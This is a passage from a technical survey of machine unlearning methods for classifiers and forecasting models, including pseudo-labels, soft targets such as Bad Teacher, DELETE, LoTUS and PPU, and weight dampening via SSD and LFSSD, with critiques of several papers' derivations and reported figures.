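MeGU's ablation found a much larger effect, but it tested random labels only in combination with MeGU's noise patterns, so it doesn't show that they work badly in general. MeGU adds these patterns to each forget image, and one of them pulls the image towards its new class. When Wang and colleagues replaced MeGU's labels with random ones, a ResNet-18 still classified 56.5% of CIFAR-100's rockets correctly, compared with 0% for the full method. Ordinary random relabelling, which doesn't use the patterns, also reached 0% in their main experiment.

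For random forgetting, the most direct evidence comes from the quantised networks. When a 4-bit ResNet-18 had to forget 10% of CIFAR-100, the Average Gap from the retrained model was 3.11 points with Similar Labels and 4.10 with random labels. Most of the improvement was on data outside the forget set, where the gap in retain accuracy fell from 3.52 to 2.09 points and the gap in test accuracy from 6.52 to 5.16. On the forget set, the gap in MIA score fell from 5.27 to 4.25 points, while the gap in forget accuracy changed little, from 1.09 to 0.95.

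### Is the runner-up the retrained model's answer?

For class forgetting, the nearest wrong class often seems to be the one a retrained model would predict. Chen and colleagues compared the labels UNSC assigned to CIFAR-10's cat images with the predictions of a model retrained without cats. The two distributions over classes were similar, and they found the same on FashionMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-100. This supports the nearest-class argument over MeGU's preference for evenly spread labels. However, the comparison only covers the totals for each class, and two sets of labels can contain the same number of dogs and frogs but assign them to different cat images.

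A label can be too strong a target even when it names the class a retrained model would predict. *Boundary Unlearning* found that retrained models place forgotten images near the edges of other classes, where predictions are uncertain. Training on an ordinary label such as "dog" pushes the model towards full confidence in that class, and enough training would move the image well past the edge.

For random forgetting, the assumption fails for most examples. The retrained models in the quantised-network experiments were trained without the forget set but still classified 93.38% of it correctly on CIFAR-10 and 74.76% on CIFAR-100. Every rule that excludes the true class therefore assigns a label that differs from the retrained model's prediction on at least those shares of the forget set, whichever wrong class it picks. *Targeted Unlearning* acknowledges that requiring misclassification departs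 from the standard definition of unlearning.

Similar Labels nevertheless produced a forget accuracy of 75.71% on CIFAR-100, within a percentage point of retraining. All of its pseudo-labels were wrong, so the model can only have reached that accuracy by failing to learn most of them. Training on retained data kept pulling forget examples back towards their true classes. The method weights the two losses by the size of their gradients so that neither dominates, and this balance produced the close match with retraining.

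The balance can easily be different. When Wang and colleagues made a ResNet-18 forget 100 random CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on those images was 94.4% for the retrained model, 85.6% for MeGU and 55.4% for random relabelling. MeGU also used noise patterns and different training settings, so the improvement over random relabelling can't be attributed to its labels alone, and its accuracy was still almost nine points below the retrained model's. The MIA score was 74.4% after retraining and 34.0% after MeGU. Wang and colleagues count the lower score as better privacy, but compared with retraining it shows over-forgetting.

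### Labels for forecasts

A forecasting model predicts numbers, so it has no runner-up class to use as a label. In *On Unlearning for Time-Series Forecasting*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the retrained model's forecast directly and use the estimate as the label.

They first work out which training examples a deletion affects. Each example is a window of past values and the future values to predict, and neighbouring windows overlap. With 24 past values and one future value, a single deleted reading appears in 25 windows, and all of them go into the forget set. Their method, RDTU, then builds a label for each window:

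1. Fit a simple predictor on the retained windows only. It compares windows using the neural tangent kernel, which treats two inputs as similar if small weight changes affect the network's output for both in similar ways. Fitting this predictor takes one regression instead of a full training run.
2. Fit a second such predictor on all the data and subtract its forecasts from those of the original model. The differences show what the simple predictor misses about the real network.
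3. Train a small diffusion model, which generates values by gradually removing noise, to produce these differences. Its inputs include a score for how poorly other windows cover the pattern in question.
4. Add a generated difference to the forecast from step 1, and fine-tune the original model on the result together with retained data.

The first step uses only retained data, but the correction in steps 2 and 3 uses the full dataset, including the true values the model is supposed to forget, so the labels could carry some of that information back into the model. Shi and colleagues assume that a small deletion leaves the pattern of differences roughly unchanged.

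They tested RDTU on a transformer with four datasets: air pollution, road traffic, brain recordings (EEG) and body movement (HAR70+). The table shows the normalised error between each model's forecasts on the forget set and the retrained model's.

| Dataset | Original model | Random labels | Labels from step 1 only | RDTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Quality | 6.56% | 54.21% | 5.24% | 4.63% |
| Traffic | 15.57% | 52.52% | 11.38% | 9.93% |
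| EEG | 5.24% | 60.02% | 4.27% | 3.75% |
| HAR70+ | 11.96% | 45.32% | 9.84% | 9.77% |

Random labels left the model much further from the retrained model than doing nothing. A membership inference attack alone would not have revealed this. On Air Quality, the attack scored 0.507 after random labelling, where 0.5 is chance, even though the model's test error had more than doubled. Labels from the retained data brought the model closer to the retrained model on all four datasets, and the first step accounted for most of the improvement. RDTU took 11.7 seconds on Air Quality, compared with 26.3 for retraining, so the better labels took up a good part of the time that unlearning is meant to save.

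## What changes when the target is a probability distribution?

Training on a single wrong label pushes a model to predict that label confidently. A soft target can instead represent an uncertain prediction, or one that still favours the true class. When the examples to forget are chosen at random, a retrained model usually still favours their true classes.

Most methods with soft targets measure the distance between the target y and the model's probabilities p with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

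KL(y‖p) = Σᵢ yᵢ log(yᵢ / pᵢ)

The KL divergence KL(y‖p) between the target distribution y and the model's predicted distribution p is zero when the two are equal. It differs from the cross-entropy only by a term that depends on y alone, so its gradient with respect to the logits is still p − y. If the target gives every class some probability, training can reach a point where this gradient is zero, which is impossible with a one-hot label. How well the method works then depends largely on how close the target is to the retrained model's output.

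### Uniform targets and untrained teachers

The simplest soft target is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes probability 1/K and is also the average of random labels drawn from all classes. It would be right if a retrained model gave every class equal probability on the forgotten images, which it rarely does.

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, take the target from a randomly initialised network. Their method, usually called Bad Teacher, is a form of distillation, in which a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher:

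1. Copy the original model to create the student.
2. For each forget example, minimise the KL divergence between the untrained network's output and the student's.
3. For each retained example, minimise the divergence between the original model's output and the student's.

Training uses the whole forget set and a small part of the retain set. It needs no class labels, and the developer only has to mark which examples to forget.

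An untrained network's output reflects its random weights and is often close to uniform, but it can favour some classes. *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (2023) averages the outputs of several untrained networks and corrects for this bias.

Chundawat and colleagues acknowledge that completely random predictions are undesirable. They propose a score, ZRF, which approaches 1 as the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set approach those of the untrained network, and they recommend comparing it with the score on test images. Yet their training target pushes the score towards 1. In ten experiments on CIFAR-20 subclasses, the score was 0.98 or 0.99 after Bad Teacher and between 0.87 and 0.98 after retraining. The table shows some of the ResNet-18 results, including membership attack scores.

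| Forgotten subclass | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, Bad Teacher | Attack, retrained | Attack, Bad Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 3% | 2% | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Lamp | 14% | 5% | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Baby | 82% | 77% | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Sea | 83% | 84% | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Forget accuracy is surprisingly close to the retrained model's, given that the targets carry no information about the images. Accuracy depends only on the top class, so a nearly flat output still counts as correct if the true class is slightly more probable than the others. The attack scores are much further from the retrained model's, which suggests that the outputs are too uncertain.

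Other tests cast doubt on whether Bad Teacher makes a model forget. *RULER* (2026) applied a simplified version of the method to tabular data. This version passed the tests on the model's outputs, but when the forget set was 1% of the data, it moved the forgotten records further from the retained ones than four other methods did. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), Bad Teacher reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% for eight of the ten classes tested, but one relearning attack brought it back to between 70% and 98%.

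A teacher with some training gives more realistic targets. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) trains one on a selected "support set" until it reaches a chosen accuracy. The results barely changed as this accuracy threshold varied from 30% to 99%, so the teacher doesn't need to be very accurate. Mirlach and colleagues' averages over held-out images serve a similar purpose.

### Removing the true class

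DELETE, the method in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), preserves the original model's relative probabilities for the other classes. It sets the true class's probability to zero in the original model's output and rescales the rest to sum to one. If the original model gives a cat picture the probabilities 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for truck, the target probabilities are 0, 0.70 and 0.30.

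They derive this target by splitting the loss in two. Let c be the forgotten class, and let ŷ and p̂ be the target and the prediction over the other classes, each rescaled to sum to one. Then

KL(y‖p) = KL([y_c, 1 − y_c] ‖ [p_c, 1 − p_c]) + (1 − y_c) · KL(ŷ‖p̂)

The first term controls how much probability the forgotten class gets, and the second controls how the remaining classes share the rest. DELETE sets y_c to zero and takes ŷ from the original model. Since the model starts as a copy of the original, the second term is zero at first and grows only if training changes the proportions among the other classes.

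Ordinary relabelling does control the classes other than the new label, although Zhou and colleagues argue that it leaves them "unsupervised". With the label "dog", the gradient at the truck logit is 0.03 − 0 = 0.03, so training pushes truck's probability towards zero. But relabelling erases the proportions between these other classes, which DELETE preserves.

The target assumes that a retrained model would never predict the true class and would divide the probability among the other classes in the same proportions as the original model. This is plausible for class forgetting. In an image segmentation experiment, for example, a model retrained without dogs labelled dogs as similar animals such as cats or cows, and DELETE reproduced this. For random forgetting, assigning the true class zero probability is as wrong as using any false label. DELETE also needs the true label to identify which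 class to remove.

Zhou and colleagues tested class forgetting with ResNet-18. The table shows accuracy on test images of the retained classes. Unless marked, the unlearning methods used only the forget set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | CIFAR-100, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 95.20% | 77.64% | 80.35% |
| DELETE | 95.03% | 76.57% | 79.30% |
| Random labels | 82.18% | 66.99% | 59.35% |
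| Boundary Shrink | 84.56% | 68.46% | 61.90% |
| Bad Teacher | 87.13% | 71.38% | 55.07% |
| Bad Teacher with retained data | 94.98% | 77.63% | – |

DELETE's accuracy on test images of the forgotten classes was 0% in both single-class experiments and 1.2% with 20 classes. Bad Teacher matched DELETE's accuracy on the retained classes only when it could also train on retained data.

An ablation on CIFAR-10 tested the two parts of the target separately. Keeping a quarter of the true class's original probability raised accuracy on forgotten test images from 0% to 37.3%. Making the other classes' probabilities more equal reduced retained accuracy to 76.9% at a moderate setting and 18.8% at the strongest. Random wrong labels also average out to equal probabilities across the other classes, but retained accuracy was 82.2% with that baseline, so the drop to 18.8% probably depends on the training settings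 as well as the target.

### Negative label smoothing

Di, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning*, combine a modified target with gradient ascent, which moves the model away from the target. Their method, UGradSL, uses the formula for label smoothing,

y^α = (1 − α) · y + α/K

but with a negative α. With ten classes and α = −0.5, the true class gets 1.45 and each of the others gets −0.05. These values sum to one but aren't probabilities.

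Suppose the model gives a cat picture 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for each other class. Ignoring the learning rate, a step of plain gradient ascent changes the cat logit by 0.91 − 1 = −0.09 and each other logit by +0.01. With the smoothed target, the changes are 0.91 − 1.45 = −0.54 and +0.06, six times as large. Smoothing thus makes up for the weak signal that gradient ascent gives on confident predictions. However, the forgetting term pushes the cat logit down at every probability, so it doesn't stop when the model reaches the retrained model's level. Di and colleagues add an ordinary loss on retained data to limit the damage.

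The analysis assumes that an unlearned model should be wrong about forget examples, with equally low confidence in each wrong class. Its theorem shows that some negative α brings the weights closer to the retrained model's than plain gradient ascent does, if certain update directions are suitably aligned. A developer can't check this alignment without the retrained weights.

The printed algorithm also has the wrong sign. It sets α to the share of retained examples in a batch that lie close to the forget example, so α is never negative. With α = +0.5, the target for cat is 0.55. Ascent from 0.91 moves away from 0.55, making the model more certain that the picture shows a cat. The formula also gives the largest α to examples with many close neighbours, which Di and colleagues argue need the least forgetting. The code presumably differs from the printed algorithm.

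UGradSL took about 0.01 hours to forget one class of ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, while retraining took 26 hours. UGradSL's Average Gap was 2.23 points. Di and colleagues print a gap of 16.93 for random labels, but the scores in the same row give 4.05. Their random-forgetting experiment on CIFAR-100 has the same problem, with a printed gap of 19.07 for random labels where the scores give 7.41. In that experiment, UGradSL+, a longer version that passes through the whole retain set, had a gap of 3.75. Both versions of UGradSL still have smaller gaps than random labels, but the differences are much smaller than the printed ones.

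The error reverses the result for forgetting a subclass. The paper reports a gap of 2.40 for UGradSL+ after tuning it to match retraining, but the model misclassified 78.4% of the forget set, compared with 13.3% for the retrained model. The actual gap is 32.2 points, worse than the 28.7 for random labels. The shorter UGradSL had a gap of 7.0.

### Raising uncertainty by a limited amount

*LoTUS* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) addresses random forgetting. It divides the information in a model's output about the forget set into general information, such as the body shape that cats share, and information specific to those images, such as one cat's fur pattern. Unlearning should remove only the specific information. A model has no specific information about images it never trained on, so its outputs on such images show how much information should remain.

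Formally, they require the unlearned model's mutual information with the forget images to equal the original model's mutual information with similar unseen images. Mutual information is hard to estimate, so they replace this condition with one on accuracy:

Acc(unlearned model, forget set) = Acc(original model, unseen images)

The argument for the replacement uses Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the error when guessing one variable from another. The derivation applies it to guessing the image itself, whereas accuracy is about guessing the image's class. Equal uncertainties also don't guarantee equal errors, because the inequality only bounds the error from below. The "information-theoretic bound" is therefore an accuracy target in practice. This target is sensible even without the derivation, because a model retrained without the forget images should classify them about as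 well as other unseen images.

LoTUS uses the original model as a fixed teacher and starts the student as a copy. It makes the teacher's output π on forget examples less certain with a temperature τ and random noise g:

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

At each epoch it sets

τ = exp(α · [Acc(unlearned model, forget set) − Acc(original model, unseen images)])

where α is usually 2. If the student classifies 100% of the forget set correctly and the original model classifies 91% of unseen images correctly, τ is exp(0.18), or about 1.2. Without noise, this changes the target for the example picture from 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to about 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. As the student's accuracy falls towards 91%, τ returns to 1, and below 91% it sharpens the target again.

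Both accuracies require true labels, though the teacher's outputs do not. The unseen images can be synthetic. On CIFAR-10, generated images worked about as well as real ones. LoTUS also trains on 30% of the retain set, with the teacher's sharpened outputs as labels.

Spartalis and colleagues removed 10% of the training data in each of these experiments:

| Network and dataset | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, LoTUS | Average Gap, LoTUS | Average Gap, next best |
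|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 92% | 96% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| ViT, Tiny-ImageNet | 90% | 96% | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 99% | 3.50 | 7.50 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 57% | 81% | 12.00 | 16.50 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 58% | 91% | 16.75 | 19.25 |

LoTUS had the smallest gap in all five, and no other method's outputs on the forget set were closer to the retrained model's. On the ViT with CIFAR-100, it took 7 minutes, compared with 112 for retraining. The large leads on ResNet-18 partly reflect weak baselines. For example, fine-tuning on retained CIFAR-100 data lowered retain accuracy to 41%, compared with 94% for the retrained model, which suggests that the training settings were badly chosen.

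Forget accuracy stayed too high in every row, so LoTUS under-forgets by the measure it was designed to control. The form of the target probably explains this. Changing the temperature never changes which class comes first. Gumbel noise can, but each class still comes first with exactly its original probability. In the example, cat stays first in 90% of draws, and the top class of a memorised image, with a probability of 0.99, stays first in 99%. Spartalis and colleagues argue that the high accuracy shows the model remains useful, but a retrained ResNet-18 would get many more of the forget images wrong.

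The LoTUS paper also tests unlearning 5,000 images from a ViT trained on ImageNet, without a retrained model for comparison. Instead, it compares the unlearned model's average outputs on the forget set with the original model's on unseen images. LoTUS reduced the distance between them from 1.22 to 1.11, while all eight other methods increased it. Retain accuracy stayed at 94% with LoTUS but fell to 77% on average with Bad Teacher.

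The table shows the target each source gives for the same cat picture, in the order cat, dog, truck.

| Source | Target | Assumed prediction of a retrained model | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | No preference | None |
| Bad Teacher | Depends on random weights | Like an untrained network's | None |
| DELETE | 0, 0.70, 0.30 | Never the true class | Forget set |
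| UGradSL, α = −0.5 | Away from 1.33, −0.17, −0.17 | Wrong, with low confidence | Forget set |
| LoTUS, τ = 1.2, before noise | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | As accurate as on unseen images | Forget set and unseen images |

### Pseudo-Probability Unlearning

The methods above choose a target for each image separately. Pseudo-Probability Unlearning (PPU) adjusts the targets for the whole training set together before it changes any weights. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AdaProb*, present a later version under that new name. They start from uniform targets but expect an attacker to recognise such artificial outputs, so they try to make the targets resemble the model's normal predictions:

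1. Build a matrix g with a row for each training image and a column for each class. Fill the forget rows with 1/K and the retained rows with the original model's outputs f.
2. Fix the total of each column, M_k, which is the probability that class k receives over all images.
3. Look for the matrix that minimises Σ KL(gᵢ‖fᵢ) over the forget rows plus λ · Σ KL(gⱼ‖fⱼ) over the retained rows, while every row sums to one and every column keeps its total.
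4. Solve this with one multiplier α_k per class. Each round multiplies the forget entries in column k by exp(−α_k) and the retained entries by exp(−α_k/λ). It then adds η · (column total − M_k) to α_k, where η is a step size, so a column that is too large shrinks in the next round.
5. Fine-tune the network by gradient descent until its outputs approach the final matrix.

None of these steps reads a true label, but PPU needs the retained inputs.

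Zhao and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to a unique optimum, using the fact that the KL divergence is strictly convex in g and the constraints are linear. The proof covers only the matrix. The loss in step 5 is not convex in the network's weights, and the network may be unable to produce the chosen matrix.

The first version of the paper also reversed the direction of the KL divergence between the objective and the Lagrangian, the function that combines the objective with the constraints. *AdaProb* prints KL(g‖f) in both places, which is the direction that leads to exponential updates. But the printed update is still incomplete. Setting the derivative to zero while keeping the row sums fixed gives, for a forget row,

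gᵢₖ = fᵢₖ · exp(−α_k) / Zᵢ

where Zᵢ makes the row sum to one. The paper leaves out Zᵢ, so the rows generally stop being probability distributions once the multipliers change. It also multiplies an undefined matrix ĝ where the derivation requires the original outputs f.

The class totals cause a larger problem. The paper defines M_k as the column sum of g, but M_k is supposed to constrain that same sum, so the constraint's effect depends on which g is used to compute M_k.

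Suppose the totals come from the original outputs and PPU has to forget all 5,000 images of CIFAR-10's cat class. If the original model is nearly certain about its training images, the cat probabilities sum to about 5,000 over the training set. With uniform outputs, the forgotten images would contribute only 500 of this. The other 4,500 would have to come from the 45,000 retained images, giving them an average cat probability of 10%. However, the original outputs already satisfy every constraint and have zero divergence from themselves, so they are the unique optimum and PPU forgets nothing.

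If the totals come from the matrix in step 1, the cat column sums to about 500. The forget images then have an average cat probability of about 0.1, and the retained images barely change. This works for forgetting a whole class but not part of one. With 100 of the 5,000 cats to forget, the cat column total is 4,900 + 10 = 4,910. At the default λ = 1, the correct solution treats forget rows and retained rows identically. If the original model was equally confident about all the cats, each one gets a cat probability of 4,910/5,000, or 0.982, including the 100 to be forgotten.

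ĝ may instead be the matrix from step 1. Its columns already have the required totals, so the multipliers stay at zero and the forget rows stay uniform. PPU would then just be fine-tuning on uniform targets. The equations therefore don't determine what the method does, and its results may depend heavily on the code and on how long the weight update runs.

### PPU's results

Zhao and colleagues tested PPU on CIFAR-10 and on Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten people from VGGFace2. They used ALL-CNN, a convolutional network, and compared PPU with SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its original outputs on the forget set and keeps it close to them on retained data. SCRUB+R is a variant of SCRUB. The table gives error rates for their privacy task, in which the error on the forget set should match the retrained model's.

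| Method | CIFAR-10, forget error | CIFAR-10, test error | Lacuna-10, forget error | Lacuna-10, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 26.67% | 16.71% | 0.33% | 1.50% |
| Original | 0.00% | 16.71% | 0.00% | 1.57% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.67% | 22.43% | 1.34% | 4.90% |
| SCRUB | 33.00% | 17.01% | 0.00% | 1.67% |
| SCRUB+R | 26.33% | 16.88% | 0.00% | 1.67% |
| PPU | 25.35% | 18.05% | 0.05% | 1.05% |

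On CIFAR-10, PPU came within 1.3 points of the retrained model's forget error, although SCRUB+R was closer and had a lower test error. Lacuna-10 is a weak test of forgetting because the original model is already within a third of a point of the retrained one.

With a forget set of 100 images from one class, PPU also did well against an attack that tries to separate forgotten images from test images (chance accuracy is 50%). With ALL-CNN, the attack's accuracy was 50.0% after PPU, 48.7% after retraining and 71.4% on the original model. With ResNet-18, the figures were 58.0%, 54.0% and 65.3%. PPU took less than half as long as SCRUB.

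The full output distributions match retraining less well. On ResNet-18, the KL divergence between the unlearned and retrained models' outputs on the CIFAR-10 forget set was 7.89 for PPU and 7.79 for SCRUB. On Lacuna-10, it was 5.76 for PPU and 5.88 for SCRUB. Since the two methods are nearly the same distance from the retrained model, these results are not evidence that PPU's matrix produces a more realistic distribution.

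The amount of forgetting also depends strongly on λ. In a small experiment with five CIFAR classes, the forget error was 80%, 56%, 23% and 30% for λ = 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the retain error never exceeded 0.21%. The retain error is therefore of almost no use for choosing λ, and a developer needs an estimate of the retrained model's forget error.

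## Can forgetting be done by shrinking weights, without a loss or labels?

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. Unlike the methods so far, which train the model towards some target, it has no target and does no training. Foster and colleagues expect such weights to exist because large networks memorise some of their training examples and because weights in later layers often specialise in particular features. Saliency masks, like the one in SalUn, also pick out weights by their gradients, but the developer then trains those weights instead of shrinking them.

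### How SSD selects and shrinks weights

SSD measures a weight's importance by its Fisher information, which describes how strongly a small change in the weight alters the model's predicted distribution. In practice this is the average squared gradient of the loss L over a dataset D:

Iᵢ(D) = (1/|D|) Σ (∂L(x, y)/∂θᵢ)²

The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, but SSD uses only its diagonal, which has one entry per weight. Elastic Weight Consolidation, an older method for training a network on several tasks in turn, uses the same diagonal to decide which weights to protect, as *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) explains. SSD uses it to decide which weights to shrink:

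1. After training, compute each weight's importance on all the training data, I_all, and store it. The developer can then delete the data.
2. When a request arrives, compute each weight's importance on the forget set, I_forget.
3. Select a weight if I_forget > α · I_all.
4. Multiply each selected weight by β = min(λ · I_all / I_forget, 1).

With the usual settings of α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with an importance of 0.60 on the forget set and 0.03 on all data has a ratio of 20, which is above the threshold α. SSD therefore multiplies the weight by 0.03/0.60, cutting it to 5% of its size. A weight with importances of 0.12 and 0.03 has a ratio of only 4, so SSD leaves it unchanged.

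Foster and colleagues developed this rule from a cruder one, which sets every weight with any importance for the forget set to zero. That would wreck the model, because nearly all weights matter at least slightly to the forget set. The threshold α protects the shared weights, and β is meant to shrink a weight just over the threshold less than one far above it. At the usual settings, though, β adds little gradation, because every selected weight has a ratio above 10 and shrinks to less than 10% of its size, while a weight with a ratio of 9.9 doesn't change at all. For faces they used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, which shrinks every selected weight to less than 0.2% of its size, almost the same as setting it to zero.

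The importance scores also don't show whether a weight raises or lowers the cat score, because squaring the gradient removes its sign. Shrinking a weight that lowers the score makes "cat" more likely. Nothing in the rule steers the model towards the retrained model's accuracy, so the amount of forgetting depends on α and λ.

Comparing the forget set with the retain set would be more natural than comparing it with all the data, but it would take a new pass over the retain set for every request. Foster and colleagues argue that the two comparisons are nearly identical when the forget set is small. However, using all the data limits the ratio I_forget/I_all. If the forget set is a fraction f of the data, then I_all is at least f · I_forget, so the ratio can't exceed 1/f. This limit is 100 for one class of CIFAR-100 but only 10 for one class of CIFAR-10, where no weight could pass a threshold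 of α = 10.

The original code exceeds this limit by accident. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* that it averages the gradients within each batch before squaring them. Suppose a weight has gradient g on every image of the forgotten class and zero on images of the other nine. A batch from the forget set gives g². A mixed batch, with a tenth of its images from that class, has an average gradient of g/10 and gives g²/100, so the ratio is 100 instead of 10.

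### Importance from the output alone

Loss-free SSD (LFSSD) keeps SSD's rules for selecting and shrinking weights but replaces its importance measure. The new measure comes from *Memory Aware Synapses* (MAS; Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017), which penalises changes to important weights so that a network can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

MAS measures how sensitive the network's output is to each weight, instead of how sensitive the loss is. This removes the need for labels. It also avoids a difficulty at the end of training, when the loss is near a minimum and its gradients are close to zero. A network with K outputs would need K backward passes to compute the sensitivity of each one, so Aljundi and colleagues square the outputs and add them up, which leaves a single number to differentiate:

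Ωᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ |∂‖f(xₖ)‖² / ∂θᵢ|

Here f(xₖ) is the network's output for the k-th of N inputs. LFSSD computes Ω on all the training inputs and stores it. When a forget request arrives, it computes Ω again on the forget inputs and puts the two values into SSD's rule. JiT, another method from the same group, does not need the stored values.

### Probabilities or logits?

The result depends on whether "output" means the softmax probabilities or the logits, which Foster and colleagues don't specify. In *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, Benzing (2020) describes the same ambiguity in MAS. The MAS paper suggests the probabilities, but the code appears to use the logits.

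With probabilities, let S = Σ pₖ² be the squared norm. The derivative of pₖ with respect to logit zⱼ is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) when k = j and −pₖpⱼ otherwise, which gives

∂S/∂zⱼ = 2pⱼ(pⱼ − S)

This is zero when the model is completely confident, because S and the top probability are both 1 and all the other probabilities are 0. It is also zero for a uniform prediction, where every pⱼ and S equal 1/K. The table compares it with the gradient of the ordinary loss for a cat picture with the correct label.

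| Prediction (cat, dog, truck) | Gradient of the squared norm | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.15, −0.10, −0.05 | −0.10, 0.07, 0.03 |
| 0.99, 0.007, 0.003 | 0.019, −0.014, −0.006 | −0.010, 0.007, 0.003 |
| ⅓ each | 0, 0, 0 | −0.67, 0.33, 0.33 |

In the first two rows, the two gradients are nearly proportional with opposite signs, and the absolute value in Ω removes the difference in sign. When one class dominates the prediction, raising the squared norm is almost the same as raising that class's probability. LFSSD uses no labels, but with probabilities as the output it therefore works much as if the model's top prediction were a pseudo-label.

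The two measures differ most when the top prediction isn't the label. If the picture in the first row had the label "dog", the loss gradient would be 0.90, −0.93 and 0.03, so the picture would count heavily in SSD but only lightly in LFSSD. In the catalogue of copyrighted images that Foster and colleagues want to remove, an image that fits none of the classes may get a nearly uniform prediction, as in the last row, and would then contribute almost nothing to the importance scores.

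With logits, the gradient of the squared norm is 2zⱼ, which doesn't vanish for confident predictions. But Benzing notes that adding a constant to all the logits changes this importance without changing any prediction. For example, logits of 3, 0 and −1 for cat, dog and truck give gradients of 6, 0 and −2. Adding 1 to each logit changes the gradients to 8, 2 and 0, so a weight that affects only the dog logit becomes important and one that affects only the truck logit becomes unimportant.

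In Benzing's experiments on learning a sequence of CIFAR tasks, average accuracy was nearly the same with logits (73.9%) as with probabilities (73.7%). But those experiments protected important weights, and the choice could matter more for a method that shrinks them.

### What a threshold of 10 means in LFSSD

Benzing also shows that the MAS importance is approximately proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. The argument has three steps:

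1. If the model is confident, the gradient of the squared norm is about 2p² times the gradient of log p, where p is the probability of the top class. The table above follows this rule closely in its first two rows.
2. If the model is about equally confident on most examples, the factor 2p² is roughly constant, so the MAS importance is proportional to the average absolute gradient of log p.
3. If the gradients scatter around zero like a normal distribution, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of their average square. That average square is the Fisher information.

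The correlation between MAS importance and the square root of the Fisher information was about 0.9 on scrambled images of handwritten digits and close to 1 on the CIFAR tasks.

The constants cancel when LFSSD divides one importance by another, so its ratio should be about the square root of SSD's. A threshold of α = 10 in LFSSD would then correspond to a Fisher ratio of about 100. The weight with a Fisher ratio of 20, which SSD cut to 5%, would have a ratio of only about 4.5 in LFSSD, so LFSSD would leave it unchanged. To select the same weights as SSD at α = 10, LFSSD would need an α of about 3.2. It would still shrink them less, because β also depends on the ratio. For example, SSD would cut a weight with a Fisher ratio of 100 to 1% of its value, while LFSSD would cut it to 10%.

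Some of the tuned values of α fit this. Foster and colleagues used 10 in SSD and 3.5 in LFSSD for random forgetting, and 50 in SSD and 10 in LFSSD for faces. But they used 10 in both methods for CIFAR-100 classes.

The square-root rule is least reliable for highly specialised weights, which are the ones that matter here. Suppose a weight has the gradient g on the forget set, which is 1% of the data, and zero everywhere else. Its average squared gradient is g² on the forget set and 0.01g² overall, and its average absolute gradient is g on the forget set and 0.01g overall, so both ratios are 100. Over the whole dataset, this weight's gradients are mostly zeros with a few large values, which is far from a normal distribution, so the third step fails. The conversion from 10 to 100 is therefore a rough guide for moderately specialised weights.

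### Fisher information without true labels

Foster and colleagues motivate LFSSD by pointing out that Fisher information requires labels. This is true only of the empirical Fisher information, the version SSD uses, which takes the labels from the dataset. The true Fisher information averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions:

Fᵢ = E_x Σ_y p(y|x) · (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²

For a cat picture with a predicted cat probability of 0.90, the loss gradient at the cat logit is −0.10 if the label is "cat" and 0.90 otherwise. The true Fisher information at that logit is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The empirical Fisher information, which uses only the dataset's label "cat", is 0.01. The two would agree on average if the model were wrong as often as its probabilities imply, but it is wrong less often on training data it has fitted well.

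A developer could therefore run SSD without labels by sampling one label per example from the model's prediction. This would take a single backward pass, as LFSSD does, but the sampling would add some noise that LFSSD avoids.

### Results on classes, faces and single images

In the CIFAR-100 experiments with ResNet-18, SSD and LFSSD both reduced accuracy to 0% on rockets, lamps, mushrooms and the sea, each forgotten separately. Retain accuracy was between 73.6% and 76.1% for SSD and between 75.4% and 76.4% for LFSSD, compared with about 73% for the retrained models. To forget rockets, SSD changed only 1.7% of the weights. When SSD was used to forget the "baby" class, retain accuracy fell to 44.1%, perhaps because CIFAR-100 has four other classes of people. Doubling α to 20 brought it back to 73.0%. On a vision transformer, accuracy on lamps was still 36.9% after SSD but 0% after LFSSD.

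Foster and colleagues also varied α for LFSSD when forgetting rockets with ResNet-18:

| α | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | MIA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.87% | 0.00% | 26.6% |
| 5 | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 75.67% | 0.00% | 0.0% |
| 25 | 76.10% | 0.00% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 76.32% | 71.88% | 29.4% |

Any value from 5 to 25 works. Lower values make the model collapse, and higher values leave it able to recognise most rockets. A developer can find the range for class forgetting because the target accuracy on the forget set is known to be zero.

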